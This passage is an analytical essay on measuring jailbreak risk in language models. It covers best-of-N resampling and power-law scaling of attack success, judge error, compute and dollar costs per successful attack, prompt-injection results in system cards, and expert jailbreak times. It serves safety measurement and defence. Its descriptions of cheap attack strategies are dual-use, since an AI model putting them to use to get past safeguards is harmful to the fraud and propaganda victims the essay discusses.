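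Attackers who learn are much more dangerous. Lohn also considers an attacker who can beat a layer every time after beating it once. This attacker gets through after about k(1 − f)/f failures. For the ten weak layers, that is about 13 failures, compared with roughly 4,600 attempts for an attacker who never learns. Against an attacker who learns, adding layers raises the number of attempts only linearly, so it no longer offsets exponential growth by itself.

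Detection restores the defender's advantage. In Lohn's example, an attacker must break 15 layers, each taking about 20 attempts. Every attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, and when one is, the defender repairs everything the attacker has broken. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through undetected is below 5%. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate cuts that chance to around one in a hundred million. Like bans, this defence works because failed attempts have consequences. However, few chatbots have 15 separate barriers between a user and an answer, and Lohn presents the model as a simplification meant to build intuition.

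### How much output an attacker can use

The formula B(1 − r)/c implies that an attacker turns every saving into more output, which requires unlimited demand. An operation with 500 accounts, each able to post ten comments a day without attracting attention, can use only 150,000 posts a month. With a 99% refusal rate, it needs 15 million attempts, which cost about $600 at Luna's price, including 200 tokens of instructions per attempt. If the price falls 13-fold, the attempts cost $46 and the operation still publishes 150,000 posts. Refusals deter less than before, but the amount of propaganda doesn't grow until the operators get more accounts.

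Other stages of an attack can impose similar limits. In *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues divide an influence operation into four stages: someone builds a model, the propagandist gets access to it, the content reaches people, and it affects what they believe. Refusals act only on access. Musser warns that maintaining a network of fake accounts may cost more than writing the posts.

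Fraud has a different bottleneck, which is getting the money out. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that this is much harder than stealing bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route. Each mule can be used for only one or two transactions. If fraudsters are limited by how many mules they can recruit, an endless supply of convincing phishing emails won't increase their earnings.

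Herley starts from the condition that an attacker's average gain must exceed the average cost, counting failed attacks. If cost were zero, attackers would attack every target continuously and spam would crowd out all other traffic. That hasn't happened, and Herley concludes that cost is "the principal brake on attacker effort". The argument predates cheap language models, but it gives good reason to doubt any forecast that sets an attacker's total cost, not just the cost of tokens, to zero.

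Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, use the same condition to explain why most careless internet users come to no harm. Some people use their dog's name as their bank password, and an attacker who could identify them could easily rob them. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens about one account per million customers, and searching for a million dogs' names costs far more than one account is worth. If a hundred attackers try the same trick, they also all break into the same accounts and have to share the proceeds. Cheap AI could well make this competition worse, since every attacker can buy the same model.

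The strength of this argument depends on the cost of each attempt, which AI lowers. Herley describes an attacker who needs one attack in 20 to succeed, in a population where one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. The attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among people worth attacking than among the rest. If each attack became 13 times cheaper, one success in 260 would be enough, and the sign would need to be only about 38 times more common. Many careless users whom attackers now skip because they look like unprofitable targets would become worth attacking.

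Others have made this point about software and media. According to lucavauda's summary in *Failure got cheap*, a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues argues that thousands of niche programs with few users could become profitable for hackers to attack once language models make it inexpensive to find a flaw and write the code to exploit it. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) describes the same change in demand for content, where audiences that were once too small become worth producing for when production costs almost nothing. A propagandist might use the extra output to write to every village in its own dialect instead of posting more of the same comment.

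For the same reason, AI may shift the line Herley drew between scalable attacks, whose costs barely rise with the number of targets, and attacks that take work on each victim. Herley put well-researched phishing emails in the second group, along with the drawn-out manipulation that follows the first mass email in a Nigerian advance-fee scam. An AI model that can do the research and carry on the conversation would move both towards the first group. Limited demand is therefore a sound objection to counting every leaked comment as equally harmful, but a weaker objection when applied to frauds and exploits that can spread to new victims.

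### Does growth on both sides favour the defender?

Defenders have cheaper AI too. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, changes when both sides invest more. In its model of software flaws, greater effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A system has a fixed number of flaws, the attacker and defender each find some at random, and the defender fixes those it finds. If there are ten flaws and each side finds x, the attacker can expect to have found x(10 − x)/10 that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to zero when each finds all ten.

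Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. The defender must win wherever it is fully prepared, and must eventually be able to prepare everywhere. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attacker's overall success must also depend on succeeding at one or more individual points.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a defender fires i interceptors at m missiles, each interceptor has a chance h of hitting its missile, and each surviving missile has a chance q of hitting the target, the expected number of hits is

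q × m × (1 − h)^(i/m)

If i and m both increase tenfold, ten times as many missiles land. A fixed refusal rate behaves the same way. Each request meets one "interceptor", the model's decision whether to refuse, so i/m = 1. Replacing h with r and setting q = 1 turns the formula into m(1 − r), the number of leaked answers. The model checks every request, so its defence grows with the attack, but the number of leaks still grows in proportion to the number of requests. Adding an independent classifier makes i/m = 2 and, if the classifier is as good as the model, squares the leak rate, which is Lohn's argument for layers again.

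The effect of growth therefore depends on whether jailbreaks are more like missiles or more like software flaws. If there are only so many ways to trick a model, a developer that uses cheap AI to search for them could eventually find nearly all of them, and growth would favour the defence. If attackers can always find a new way to word a request, the developer never gets to that point. Requests can be worded in so many ways that the missile comparison seems closer for now, though frequent retraining could still remove the most productive tricks.

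Even in the favourable case, someone has to pay for the defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to ordinary companies, because the result assumes that these companies invest in security as attackers do. The objection applies even more strongly to the targets of influence operations and fraud, who are mostly private individuals with no security budget. Some harms may also favour the attacker at any level of investment. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. The defender then gains little from having the better model, and keeping the weaker one from answering matters more.

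## Laboratory tests that allow many attempts

Researchers who give an attacker many tries report the attack success rate after N attempts (ASR@N), the share of harmful goals achieved at least once within N attempts. An ordinary refusal test already measures ASR@1, the average leak rate, but ASR@N for larger N can't be calculated from ASR@1 alone. For example, two models can both have an ASR@1 of 1%, but after 1,000 attempts at every goal, one can have an ASR of 91% and the other 37%.

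The difference arises because real models leak more often on some prompts than on others. The formula 1 − rᴺ, which gave an attacker a 99% chance of an answer after 459 attempts, assumes that every prompt leaks equally often. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2024 experiment that drew attention to repeated attempts. With 10,000 attempts, the experiment achieved 89% of harmful goals on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

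### Why the average follows a power law

If a prompt has leak rate p, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls exponentially, because each further attempt cuts it by the same proportion. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, went back to the data of Hughes and colleagues on 159 harmful prompts and found that each prompt did behave this way. The average over all the prompts didn't. For most of the models it followed

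−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Once ASR@N is close to 1, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of goals that the attacker still hasn't achieved. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve that share. Under exponential decay, ten times as many attempts would almost eliminate it.

The chance that a prompt has never leaked falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across prompts can fall much more slowly when some prompts leak far less often than others. Suppose a test set contains prompts that leak on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of attempts. After 100 attempts at each, nearly all the 10% prompts have leaked at least once, as have 63% of the 1% prompts, but only about 10% of the 0.1% prompts and 1% of the 0.01% prompts have. After N attempts, most of the prompts that have not yet leaked are ones that leak less than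 about once in N attempts. How fast the average falls therefore depends on how many very resistant prompts the set contains.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of leak rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). They also proved the converse under mild regularity conditions. They found the same pattern when small language models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems, so it isn't unique to safety training.

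The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, whose ASR rose faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded against it at least once within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of very resistant prompts to slow the rise in its average.

The resistant prompts are also the hardest to measure. If a tester sends each prompt 100 times, one that leaks once in 1,000 tries and one that leaks once in a million will both usually show no leaks. But the tester still knows what share of prompts showed none. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution of leak rates that matches that share, and used it to estimate the exponent b. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of what they got by fitting a straight line to the curve.

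### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that leak rates across prompts follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). For a given mean, a smaller α puts more prompts close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over the distribution gives the exact share of goals that survive N attempts:

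1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) × Γ(β+N)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N this simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α)

so α plays the part of the exponent b.

The table uses the exact formula to compare three imaginary models, each with an average leak rate of 1%. Leak rates across prompts follow Beta(1, 99) for the first model and Beta(0.1, 9.9) for the second. The third leaks 1% of the time on every prompt.

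| Attempts per goal | Every prompt at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

All three would publish a refusal rate of 99%. Under Beta(1, 99), only about 1% of prompts leak less than once in 10,000 tries. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9) more than half do, and the 1% average comes mostly from a small minority of prompts, with about one in 40 leaking more than 10% of the time. An attacker would need around 890 attempts per goal to achieve 90% of goals against the Beta(1, 99) model, and more than 90 billion against the other. (Feng and colleagues remark that a small α makes risk grow quickly and keeps the required number of attempts modest. Their own formula implies the opposite.)

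To test the model, they combined three attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automatic judges. For each of the 12 combinations they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, which comes to 1.59 million attempts per combination. They then pretended to have only 100 attempts per request and predicted ASR@1000 from those, using

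ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

with n = 100. The predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed leak rate at face value, missed by 12.04 points. It does badly because it treats a request with no leaks in 100 tries as one that will never leak. In one case the true figure was 75.2%, the simple method gave 63.4% and the Beta model gave 74.3%. Even smaller samples can work: in two cases where ASR was already high after a few dozen attempts, ten tries per request were enough to predict ASR@50 to within two points.

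The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so the effect of further attempts varies a great deal. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of goals not yet achieved by about 31% at α = 0.16 and by about 85% at α = 0.81. The ranking of attack methods can therefore reverse as attempts increase, and a developer that tested only first attempts could focus on the wrong one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted parameters imply first-attempt success rates of roughly 27% for a method called ADV-LLM and 15% for a rival. The rival has overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 attempts, and by 1,000 it leads by 93% to 75%.

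The Beta model has limitations. Nine of the 12 combinations passed a test of fit, and the other three tended to have more requests that leaked almost always or almost never than the model predicts. The remaining errors are mostly underestimates, and the largest is 6 points. Feng and colleagues didn't test the most expensive frontier models, citing cost. A Beta distribution also implies that every prompt leaks eventually. If some share π of prompts never leaks, ASR levels off at 1 − π. A test of ordinary size can't distinguish a prompt that never leaks from one that leaks once in a million attempts.

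They also propose reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen attack success rate (ASR). For one attack on the Llama model, reaching a 95% ASR took 484 attempts, compared with a predicted 466. Multiplying that number by the price of an attempt would give a cost, much like the cost per success.

### One particular answer or any answer

ASR@N describes an attacker who keeps trying to get one particular answer. An attacker who wants bulk text can send a different prompt each time, in which case only the average leak rate matters. A thousand attempts on a thousand different prompts yield about ten answers from any of the models in the table. The published refusal rate is enough to estimate how many answers this attacker will get, provided that the test prompts resemble the attacker's.

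But a bulk attacker can also go back to whatever worked. In the Beta model, one success changes the estimate of a prompt's leak rate from Beta(α, β) to Beta(α + 1, β), so a prompt that has just leaked on its first try leaks again with probability

(α + 1)/(α + β + 1)

A prompt that has worked once has about a 2% chance of working again for the Beta(1, 99) model and about a 10% chance for the Beta(0.1, 9.9) model. The second model has a much lower ASR@1000, yet it gives five times as many successes per attempt to someone who finds one prompt that works and reuses it. Uneven leak rates protect the most dangerous information if the resistant prompts are the ones that ask for it, but they help a spammer who will accept any of a hundred wordings. A low ASR@1000 may therefore be poor reassurance about influence operations.

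### When growth turns exponential

A strong enough attack can remove the group of resistant prompts that keeps growth slow. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, derive a formula that covers both cases:

1 − ASR@N ~ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

C and ν are constants. μ depends on the most resistant prompts. If p̂ is the upper limit on any prompt's probability of producing a safe response, then μ = −ln p̂. When some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, p̂ is 1, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If every prompt produces an unsafe response at least 0.5% of the time, μ is about 0.005, and over 1,000 attempts the exponential factor alone reduces the share of goals not yet achieved about 150-fold.

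In their experiments, attacks on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, produced this faster growth. With a stronger model, which they label GPT-Turbo-4.5, growth stayed close to a power law. The same explanation fits Llama 3 8B, the earlier exception to the power law. Frontier models are probably more like the stronger model, but one comparison is weak evidence for that, and a better attack could produce the faster growth in them too.

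The change is easy to miss in a small test. With μ = 0.001, the exponential factor is still 0.90 after 100 attempts, so the curve looks very much like a power law. After 5,000 attempts, the factor is below 0.01. Someone who extrapolated from the first 100 attempts would badly underestimate the risk.

### What the judge counts as a success

So far a leak has meant any response the judge marks as one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this definition matters much more with repeated attempts. They sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and collected 100 responses to each at an ordinary randomness setting. They then scored the responses in several ways.

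| How they judged success | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model judging the answer's quality | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | – | about 42% |

The automatic judges all rated the model perfectly safe when it gave one response per request, but their results differed by 50 percentage points when it gave 100. The keyword check counted a request as a success if even one of the 100 responses lacked the usual refusal wording, and some of those responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The quality judge rated how specific and convincing each answer was, and manual review largely confirmed the cases it had counted as successes.

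Arithmetic explains some of the gap. If a judge wrongly marks a harmless response as harmful with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in N harmless responses is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. A judge that is wrong about 1% of harmless responses will report success on 63% of goals after 100 attempts, even if the model never gives a harmful response. An error rate of 0.1% produces the same result after 1,000 attempts. A judge that is accurate enough for a refusal test with one attempt per prompt can therefore be useless for ASR@1000.

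Such errors can mimic the exponential growth that Halder and colleagues describe, because a constant rate of false alarms makes every prompt appear to leak at some minimum rate. Halder and colleagues used a small language model, Mistral-7B, as a judge, so false alarms might explain some of the faster growth they measured. The figures from Feng and colleagues also depend on the judge. At 1,000 attempts, one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

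Counting every non-refusal as harm therefore overstates the danger, and the overstatement grows with the number of attempts. In this experiment it more than doubled the apparent success rate, and the error can be far larger with other prompts. For one kind of attack, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average success rate across three models of 96.0% when judged by keywords and 2.7% when judged by answer quality. They read 50 of one model's final responses and found that 31 only restated the request.

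Errors also go the other way. The trained classifier found no successes at all for an attack that the quality judge scored at 37%.

Even after the correction, the single-attempt score is misleading. By the manual estimate, a model that refused all 50 requests when asked once gave a harmful answer to about 21 of them when asked 100 times, with the requests unaltered. The estimate is rough because it rests on one author's subjective judgement, and results from a small 2023 model are weak evidence of how often current frontier models would give harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues also leave open whether repetition reveals harmful behaviour that training only made less likely, or whether some of the extra successes are an artefact of sampling.

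### From a small test to a whole deployment

The Beta model predicts attack success when an attacker tries each goal many more times. A developer also needs to know the risk when users send many more different prompts, because the worst of a million prompts may be far more likely to draw out a harmful response than the worst of a thousand. This risk depends on the prompts most likely to succeed, whereas ASR@N at large N depends on the most resistant prompts in the set.

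In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to predict the highest leak rate in a larger set of prompts. They first estimate each test prompt's leak rate p, which they call its elicitation probability, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), that rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that the highest score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

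As an invented example, suppose the leakiest prompt in 100 leaks once in a million tries, and the leakiest in 1,000 leaks once in 10,000. The rate has gone from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the line on the logarithmic scale continues, each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size. The leakiest prompt in 10,000 then leaks about 0.2% of the time, and the leakiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test that sent 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have recorded no leaks.

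Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, seeking instructions for making it. They mostly measured how likely the target model was to produce one fixed harmful sentence. They could calculate this probability directly from the model's output probabilities, even when it was too small to detect by sampling. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

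A factor of ten is a large error for a safety claim, and some forecasts were even further off. Forecasts of the chance of at least one leak somewhere in the deployment, based on 1,000 test prompts, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The method did better in a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers sampled whole responses and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether any prompt would leak more than half the time.

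The study's longest extrapolation was by a factor of about 1,000, while a large service handles billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but nobody has checked it at that scale. They also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt. Both assumptions are doubtful for a developer's own test set, and an attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal would probably make the forecasts too low.

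Even so, the study identifies a weakness in the formula A × (1 − r). The formula is correct if 1 − r is the true average leak rate across all the prompts people send. But suppose one prompt in 100,000 always leaks. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing all such prompts, so the developer's estimate of r will usually be slightly too high. In a billion requests, those rare prompts alone would yield 10,000 answers.

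### What developers publish

Some system cards already report how often attacks succeed after different numbers of attempts, but mainly for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page, document or message that the model reads while working for someone else. These figures show what repeated attempts can achieve against commercial models and how a developer might present the results. They aren't leak rates for harmful requests, because the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

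The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's results on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, with Opus 4.8.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success |
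|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

If every attack on Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. The shortfall grows with the number of attempts, as would be expected if some targets are much harder than others. Success also depends heavily on the setting. In the Opus 4.6 system card, most attacks succeeded when the model was using a computer's screen, but none did when it was coding.

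The later models look far more resistant, but the 2.0% for Opus 5 shouldn't be compared directly with the 63% for Opus 4.5, because the attempt counts differ and the test sets may too. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3% per scenario by the 3/n rule. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in its card.

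Other developers have published fewer results for repeated attempts than Anthropic. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta gave no results for repeated attempts. OpenAI has since added prompt-injection results to its GPT-5.6 card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), failure rates were low for attacks sent through chat and higher for those sent through tools and outside content.

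Developers could publish the same columns for harmful requests. Making 100 attempts at each request in a test set the size of HarmBench's, which has 159, would take 15,900 attempts. The results from Feng and colleagues suggest that this is enough to estimate ASR@1000 to within a few percentage points, if the judge's false alarms are rare enough.

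## Measuring what a success costs the attacker

ASR@N counts all attempts equally, but some take far more effort than others. One attack pastes a harmful request into a ready-made template and runs the model once, while another runs the model more than a hundred times to choose a single change of wording. Security engineers avoid this problem by rating a system on its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to breach it. For example, an encryption key is good enough if guessing it would take more resources than any attacker has, even though anyone with unlimited time could guess it.

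Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. They argue that a developer only has to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not impossible.

### Risk plotted against computation

Their unit of effort is the floating-point operation, a single step of computer arithmetic. Running a language model takes about

2 × parameters × tokens

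operations, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion to write 250 tokens. At each step of an attack, Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations that the target model and any helper model perform. They then plot the share of harmful goals achieved so far against the average computation spent per goal. The main figure they take from this curve is the computation at which the attack has achieved half its goals. If it never achieves half, they record the cost as infinite.

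They tested ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, a similar benchmark. One type of attack used templates, and another had a second language model rewrite the prompt after each failure. A third, the gradient-based attack, used the target's internal calculations to search for effective text, which requires a copy of the model. Attacks ran for up to ten steps. Some of the HarmBench results are below, with computation in trillions of operations.

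| Model | Gradient-based: goals achieved | Computation to reach half | Templates: goals achieved | Computation to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | never | 86% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 189.0 | 83% | 24.5 |

Two of these models rank differently by success rate than by the computation an attacker needs. Under the gradient-based attack, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, looks safer than Qwen2.5-7B by success rate (67% against 73%). But the attack needed less than half as much computation to reach half the goals on the SafeRL model.

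Most of that gap comes from model size. Each step against a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.75 times as much computation as one against a 4-billion-parameter model, however well either resists. In the HarmBench results, both measures rank models of equal size in the same order. The compute figure still adds a sense of scale, but part of it reflects how much computation the target takes to run, which isn't a safeguard. An attacker who uses an API pays for tokens, not operations.

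The results for the SafeRL model also depended heavily on the attack. The extra safety training raised the cost of the template attack by only 16% and made the gradient-based attack much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, while gradient-based search finds strings of text unlike anything in that training.

The computation needed for a successful attack also varied by up to about fivefold between categories of harm within a single model. The template attack needed about five times as much computation to get the SafeRL model to comply with half the harassment requests as with half the cybercrime requests. A likely cause is that safety training data contain far more examples of some harms than others. An average over all categories would therefore overstate how much computation a would-be hacker needs to attack this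 model.

### What the computation costs in money

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median rental price in November 2026 at $1.60 an hour for the group of chips that includes the L40S, which Ehghaghi and colleagues used. Assuming the chip performs 100 trillion useful operations a second, the gradient-based attack on Qwen2.5-7B takes about four seconds per goal. Half the goals succeed with that much compute, so each success takes about eight seconds and costs about 0.36 cents. A success with the template attack costs about 0.02 cents. Even at $12.29 an hour, the highest list price IntuitionLabs found for the more powerful H100 chip in autumn 2026, the gradient-based attack would cost less than 3 cents per success.

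These conversions are probably too low. Ehghaghi and colleagues list the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, as part of the computation they count. A single judgement takes about 29 trillion operations by their formula, more than several of the totals in the table, so those totals can't include the judge in full. The running times they report avoid this problem. Gradient-based attacks on 200 goals took 3 to 10 hours of chip time, or about 2 to 8 cents per goal at $1.60 an hour. The other attacks took an hour or less, or under a cent per goal.

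Whichever figure is right, the work factor is real but would deter almost nobody, because a twentyfold increase in the cost of breaking a model does little if the cost started at a hundredth of a cent. These were small models, though, and breaking a well-defended commercial model costs far more.

A cost in dollars also needs a date. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly, but chip rental prices haven't. According to Sarı, the median for the L40S group was $1.35 an hour in October 2024, so it has risen by almost a fifth, although the mix of listings changes from month to month. Rental for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. Counting operations avoids these price swings, but the count also goes out of date when somebody invents a more efficient attack.

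### Ratios, discounts and expected harm

A developer can also report how much a defence multiplies the attacker's effort. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, present a defence that trains a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before it answers. They calculate

cost per success = average effort per goal / attack success rate

and divide the result for the defended model by the result for the undefended one. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 120 harmful goals with seven attacks that spread a request over several messages or attempts. The defence cut the average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%. It multiplied the cost per success by between 3.1 and 122, depending on the attack.

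The ratio of 122 is fragile because it depends on very few successes. The defence cut the success rate from 86.7% to 1.7%, which is two successes out of 120. An earlier stage of the same defence allowed three successes and had a ratio of 83. With no successes, the ratio would have been infinite. Each attack also had a limit on its effort, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much effort a more persistent attacker would have needed.

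Miah and colleagues counted effort in messages for some attacks and in attempts or rounds of search for others. Dividing the attacker's cost with a defence by the cost without it cancels both the unit and the price of tokens. A defence that multiplies the attacker's cost by ten still does so if tokens become 13 times cheaper. The ratio is therefore a stable way to compare defences tested with the same attack, but a poor guide to deterrence, because an attack that costs a hundredth of a cent would still cost little more than one cent after a 122-fold increase.

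The defence also makes honest users' requests more expensive for the developer to answer, because the model writes about 250 tokens of reasoning per turn even in harmless conversations. But the defended model still fully complied with 93.3% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, about the same as the undefended one, whereas the strongest rival defence reduced compliance to 53.1%.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the target model because each call gives the company another chance to notice the attack. They score a failed attack as 0 and a successful one as

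1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where K is the number of extra calls after the first and N is the most the test allows. An immediate success scores 1, and a success that uses every allowed call scores 0.8. They tested three small models from 2023 and 2024. For a gradient-based attack with a limit of 250 steps, the discount lowered the success rates of 46% to 54% by 7 to 9 percentage points.

For a prompt-rewriting attack limited to 20 steps, all three discounted scores are exactly 80% of the ordinary success rate. The attack always ran to its limit, so every success received the maximum discount and the new score added no information. The score also depends too much on the chosen limit. A success after 20 extra calls loses 0.2 points if the limit is 20, but only about 0.001 if the limit is 250, although the company had the same number of chances to notice in both cases.

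A discount based on the chance of detection would avoid this. If each call carried a 5% risk of detection, an attacker would get through 20 calls unnoticed only 36% of the time. A success after 20 calls should then score nearer 0.36 than 0.8. But outsiders rarely know a company's detection rate, which the earlier formula for bans also depends on.

The measures so far price the answer, but using the answer can be expensive too. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, define

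expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the act, given the answer

They assume that the probability falls as "execution cost" rises. This cost covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal risk that the act involves. A language model rated each request's severity and execution cost on scales that go up to 5, and people checked the cost ratings.

Chen and colleagues found that real users' harmful requests are mostly easy to carry out. Harmful prompts in two large collections of real chatbot conversations had average execution costs of 1.35 and 1.13, and prompts in four common safety benchmarks averaged about 1.5 times as much. Models were also more likely to refuse the requests that are hardest to carry out. Among requests of middling severity, attacks on one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models succeeded on 34.4% of those with the lowest execution cost and on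 none of those with the highest. Part of this difference may be reasonable if easy requests more often have innocent explanations. But a test set full of weapons questions would still make the model seem better at handling everyday misuse than it is.

Expected harm is better than a refusal rate for setting priorities, but the scales are too crude for the multiplication to mean much. On a five-point scale, a catastrophe counts as only five times as severe as a minor harm. The measure also applies to only one answer at a time. A misleading comment has low severity and takes almost no effort to post, but the total harm depends on how many such comments the operator can get published, which the formula leaves out.

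### Hours of expert work

Some of an attacker's costs don't fall when tokens get cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asks skilled people to find a universal jailbreak for a model and records how long they take.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers testing up to late 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Using a publicly known jailbreak, an expert needed about 10 minutes to get biological misuse answers from the earlier model. The later model took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. Even so, its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried.

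At an assumed $100 an hour, the cost rises from about $17 to $700. That won't stop a well-funded group, and if the jailbreak produces 10,000 answers before anyone fixes it, the cost is only about 7 cents per answer. The $700 matters more to someone with little money who needs a single answer, but their larger obstacle is probably skill, since few people can do this work and those who can may refuse to do it for them.

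The improvement is also very uneven. Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his team at the institute needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards for biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have sensibly concentrated their extra safeguards on subjects where one good answer could be disastrous, but this leaves harms that depend on volume, such as fraud and propaganda, mostly in the ten-minute group. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

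Models now seem to have more protection against misuse for hacking. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. The institute found that capability, measured by GPQA scores, explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

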